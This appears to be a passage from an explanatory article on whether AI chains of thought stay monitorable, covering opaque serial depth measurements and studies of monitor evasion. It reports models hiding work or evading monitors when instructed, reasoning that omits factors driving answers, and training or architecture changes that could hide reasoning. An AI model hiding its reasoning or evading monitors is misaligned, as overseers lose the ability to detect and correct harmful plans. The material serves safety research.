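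The argument for a forced trade-off depends mainly on the upper limits, which cover every way of setting the weights. But these limits rest on unproved conjectures and apply as inputs grow without limit. They imply that any given model must fail on some sequence of swaps without written reasoning, but they don't show how long that sequence is. It could be a hundred swaps or a billion.

### Putting a number on depth

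Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring actual models by their opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out without producing anything readable. Operations that can happen at the same time count once, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs has a depth of 10. Among the Google Gemma 3 models they analysed, they calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest and at most 11,662 for the largest.

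Showing that a trade-off is forced requires both an upper bound on the model's depth and a lower bound for the task, meaning a proof that every method of doing the task takes a longer chain of dependent steps than the model's upper bound. The theorems provide only growth rates, so they can't show that a particular act of sabotage, for example, takes more than 11,662 dependent steps.

Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) found that depth in open models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. None of the open models that reason in text had a depth above 17,000. Some newer designs feed activations back into the model in place of written tokens, which multiplies the depth by the number of such steps. For example, 1,000 steps would raise a depth of 10,000 to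 10 million.

These figures depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces many tokens in parallel and refines them over several rounds. Its depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what passes between the rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

### Necessary text may still not be revealing

The claim that hard tasks expose a model's reasoning combines three statements:

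- The computation must pass through the text.
- The text must be readable.
- The monitor must understand it well enough to notice what matters.

The theory supports only the claim that when a task is too hard for a model to do in a single forward pass, the computation must go through the text. As models improve, they can do harder tasks in a single pass.

Chains of thought are readable because models first learn to imitate human writing, so the words tend to keep their usual meanings, though no theorem guarantees this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle carry out hidden computation in ordinary-looking text, and expect that training a model to do so would eventually work. The entropy limit on hidden messages still applies, but a chain of thought with thousands of tokens leaves plenty of room for them.

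The measure used by Sheffield and colleagues deliberately counts text as readable if the model first learned from human-readable material, even if later training garbles the reasoning. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts, but a low depth doesn't show that anyone can follow what the model writes.

In early tests, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored chains of thought on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both, which was encouraging, but these models weren't trying to hide anything.

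*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that models did well on only if they reasoned in text, and tested whether they could still do well while evading a monitor. The models struggled to do so. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in these experiments as perfect or close to it.

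Bürger and colleagues then found a different kind of failure. In one of their tests, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't be a justification for an answer the model already had.

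The researchers measured how much a fact mattered by removing the sentence containing it and running the model again. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of its correct answers depended on that fact. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an item labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These two facts almost never appeared as reasons in the chains of thought.

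Most of this influence passed through the written reasoning, as the depth argument predicts. The researchers took chains of thought written without the fact and added the fact only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine item. Even so, a reader of the reasoning couldn't see this important influence on the answer.

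The tasks were harmless, and none of the four models tested had more than 31 billion parameters. It is also debatable which influences a chain of thought should mention. A fact that slightly influences many steps is harder to report than a plan that itself takes many steps. Bürger and colleagues expect, but haven't tested, that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to spend enough consecutive passes on what the monitor is meant to detect. This would reconcile their results with those of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues. It would also mean that a hard task doesn't expose a harmful plan if the plan itself is easy.

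### Measurements on GPT-6 Astra

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025, introduced a broader set of tests. In some, the researchers change the prompt, by adding a hint, for example, and the monitor has to judge whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of other cases it correctly lets through.

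The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from these tests for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought generally revealed more. Both findings match those of Guan and colleagues. But Astra's chain of thought revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths.

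OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, which suggests that developers could regain some readability by paying for extra tokens. This wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Astra revealed less than Sol even in long chains of thought in two tests, one where prompts for health advice included the patient's own opinion and one about destructive actions. The changed prompts shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning read as though it had reached them independently. Bürger and colleagues saw something similar in much smaller models.

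The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined the style of Astra's reasoning. The institute could generally understand the text, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

The best support for the depth argument comes from a test in which OpenAI asked models to solve a maths problem covertly while doing a software job. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that solving them required written reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the maths. Sol almost always failed some problems that it usually solved when it had no other task, so secrecy seems to have greatly reduced its performance.

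But both models were only told to hide the work, and a model trained to hide it might still succeed. OpenAI also found that, on tasks that need little reasoning, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

### The threshold is rising

How much reasoning counts as "little" depends on what a model can do in a single pass. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated this with maths problems that models had to answer immediately. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling about every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

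At that rate, the best models would have reached about 7 minutes by September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. But OpenAI's tests also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without written reasoning.

More layers are one possible cause, but a model can also learn to do more with the layers it has, as the card example shows. The horizon rose quickly during years when the depth of open models barely changed, which suggests that better use of the same depth was important. However, the depth of most leading models is secret.

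### How long the constraint might last

Those who see written reasoning as a useful constraint for now can point to how slowly models are getting deeper. Sheffield and colleagues argue that even scaling up by many more orders of magnitude would not make ordinary transformers much deeper. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. If so, monitors would still catch long, intricate plans, which are among the most worrying.

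Others expect training to erode the constraint. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes. Developers might penalise reasoning that a monitor flags, or accidentally let the chain of thought influence the grade. Even if they grade only the final answer, training can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. The paper adds another possible cause, rewards that don't match what the developers want.

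New designs could weaken the constraint faster. In September 2026, The Information reported that a technique behind Astra's improved performance also made the model reveal less of its thinking. The reports concerned recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Greenblatt said that if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

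OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and consider it unclear why Astra is less readable. Even a doubling in depth would match years of growth in ordinary transformers.

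One proposal is for developers to track and publish the depth of their models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) goes further by proposing a separate indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring needs. Tracking depth alone would reveal a switch to reasoning in activations, but not whether a model had learned to do more in the same number of layers or whether its writing had gradually become harder to understand.
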